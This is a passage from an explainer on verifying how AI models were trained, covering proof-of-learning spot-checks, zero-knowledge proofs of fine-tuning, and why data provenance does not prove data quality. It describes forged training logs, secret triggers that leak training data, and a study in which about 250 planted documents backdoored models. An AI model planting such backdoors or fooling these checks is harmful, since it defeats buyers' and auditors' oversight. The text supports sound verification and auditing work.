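A language model with 500 billion parameters would be a million times larger than the largest of these networks. Almost no buyer could train a reference copy, but the spot-checks might still be practical. Storage would be a problem because each saved copy, with the extra numbers needed to resume training, takes about 6 terabytes in a common training setup. Ten thousand copies would take 60,000 terabytes. SciCheck saves space by deleting most of the records after each pass through the data, but language models usually go through most of their data only once.

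Researchers have also forged logs that passed earlier versions of the check, using less computation than honest training. Drawing segments at random after the trainer has published the hashes makes this harder. However, the method cannot catch a trainer who faithfully follows a bad plan. If the plan lists a dataset full of false manuals, every segment will pass. The verifier also needs the data for each chosen segment, so proof-of-learning still requires some data access. A defence ministry could ask to run the checks inside the supplier's data centre, where the supplier might be more willing to give access.

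### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. Suppose one training step changes a weight from 0.80 to 0.75, because the step size is 0.1 and the calculated correction is 0.5:

0.80 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75

An ordinary auditor would need to see all four numbers. With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer publishes hashes that fix the numbers, then proves that the hidden numbers satisfy the equation. A real proof has to do this for every multiplication in the step. Checking such a proof usually takes much less computation than repeating the calculation (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

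Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply the idea to a language model that a company adapts for a special purpose:

1. The trainer hashes every document, then hashes the hashes in groups until only one remains. Publishing this last hash fixes the whole collection. With groups of two, the trainer can later prove that a particular document is among a billion by supplying only 30 hashes.
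2. A fixed rule chooses the documents for each training step, so the trainer cannot quietly favour some of them.
3. For each step, the trainer proves that the new weights follow from the old weights, the chosen documents and the declared training method.
4. Software combines the proofs of all the steps into one file of about 4 to 6 megabytes.
5. The buyer checks the file in less than a fifth of a second.

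The team reports that proving each training step took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds, so proving a run of 10,000 steps would take two to four days. The simplified arithmetic made the model slightly worse at predicting text. The proving times are surprisingly short if the model was large. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single use of a finished model with 13 billion parameters, and a training step involves more work than that. Other researchers should repeat the measurement before a buyer relies on it.

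Proving a network's entire training is much slower. In 2024, a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Commercial language models are far larger, so no supplier could now offer such a proof for the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from the web.

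Some narrower claims are easier to prove. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) consider differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any single record can affect the model. An army that trains a model on secret reports might want this guarantee to stop the model from repeating them. They proved that black-box tests can't confirm the guarantee, because a trainer could add a secret trigger that makes the model release its training data.

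Their own proof works for simple models of the kind Epic first used to predict sepsis. Training such a model is like rolling a ball to the bottom of a bowl, and a verifier can check that the ball is near the bottom without retracing its path. For a dataset about the size of MNIST, the proof took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the previous method. A language model's training has no single lowest point, so this saving does not apply to language models.

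A dishonest trainer could still hide things from the buyer. Akgül and colleagues start from a public model, and their proof does not cover the data its developer used. The proof also hides the training documents by design, so the buyer has to trust the trainer's description of them unless an auditor reads some. A trainer could produce ten valid models with ten random seeds and deliver the one with the most useful flaw. A buyer with only black-box access would also need evidence that the answers come from the proven model rather than another on the same server.

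Proving what a model was trained on requires the trainer's cooperation. Huang and colleagues reject zero-knowledge proofs as a way to catch companies that train on stolen data, because those companies will not supply them. A defence ministry can make the proof a condition of a $200 million contract, but it has to ask before training begins, because a supplier that kept no records cannot produce them afterwards.

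### A true record of bad data

Even a perfect proof of which data a trainer used would not show that the data were good. Allen and colleagues give the example of software that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can prove that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, a supplier could prove that its model was trained on 50,000 army maintenance manuals even if one of them gave the wrong torque for a helicopter's rotor bolts.

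A small amount of bad data can compromise a model. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The number was roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If 250 such documents were hidden among a billion, an auditor who read 300 at random would have about a 1 in 13,000 chance of finding one. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to read 12 million. An honest trainer could still supply a valid proof of what the model was trained on, because the planted documents really were in the collection.

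The proof also would not show what the model learned from good data. The runway warning system in the earlier example trained on genuine, correctly labelled photographs and still learned to respond to the lights. Three language models that learned from much the same web pages could share such a mistake. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* tells staff that they can now get a first, second and third opinion from GenAI.mil. If all three models repeat the same common error about a foreign missile's range, staff gain little by asking more than one.

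Proofs about training data would be most useful for making tests trustworthy. If a supplier commits to its training documents and proves that the model came from them, an auditor with access to the documents can search them for the test questions. If the auditor found no exact copies, the buyer could put more weight on the score. The auditor would still have to look for reworded questions, and someone who knows the work would have to decide whether the test includes the right questions.
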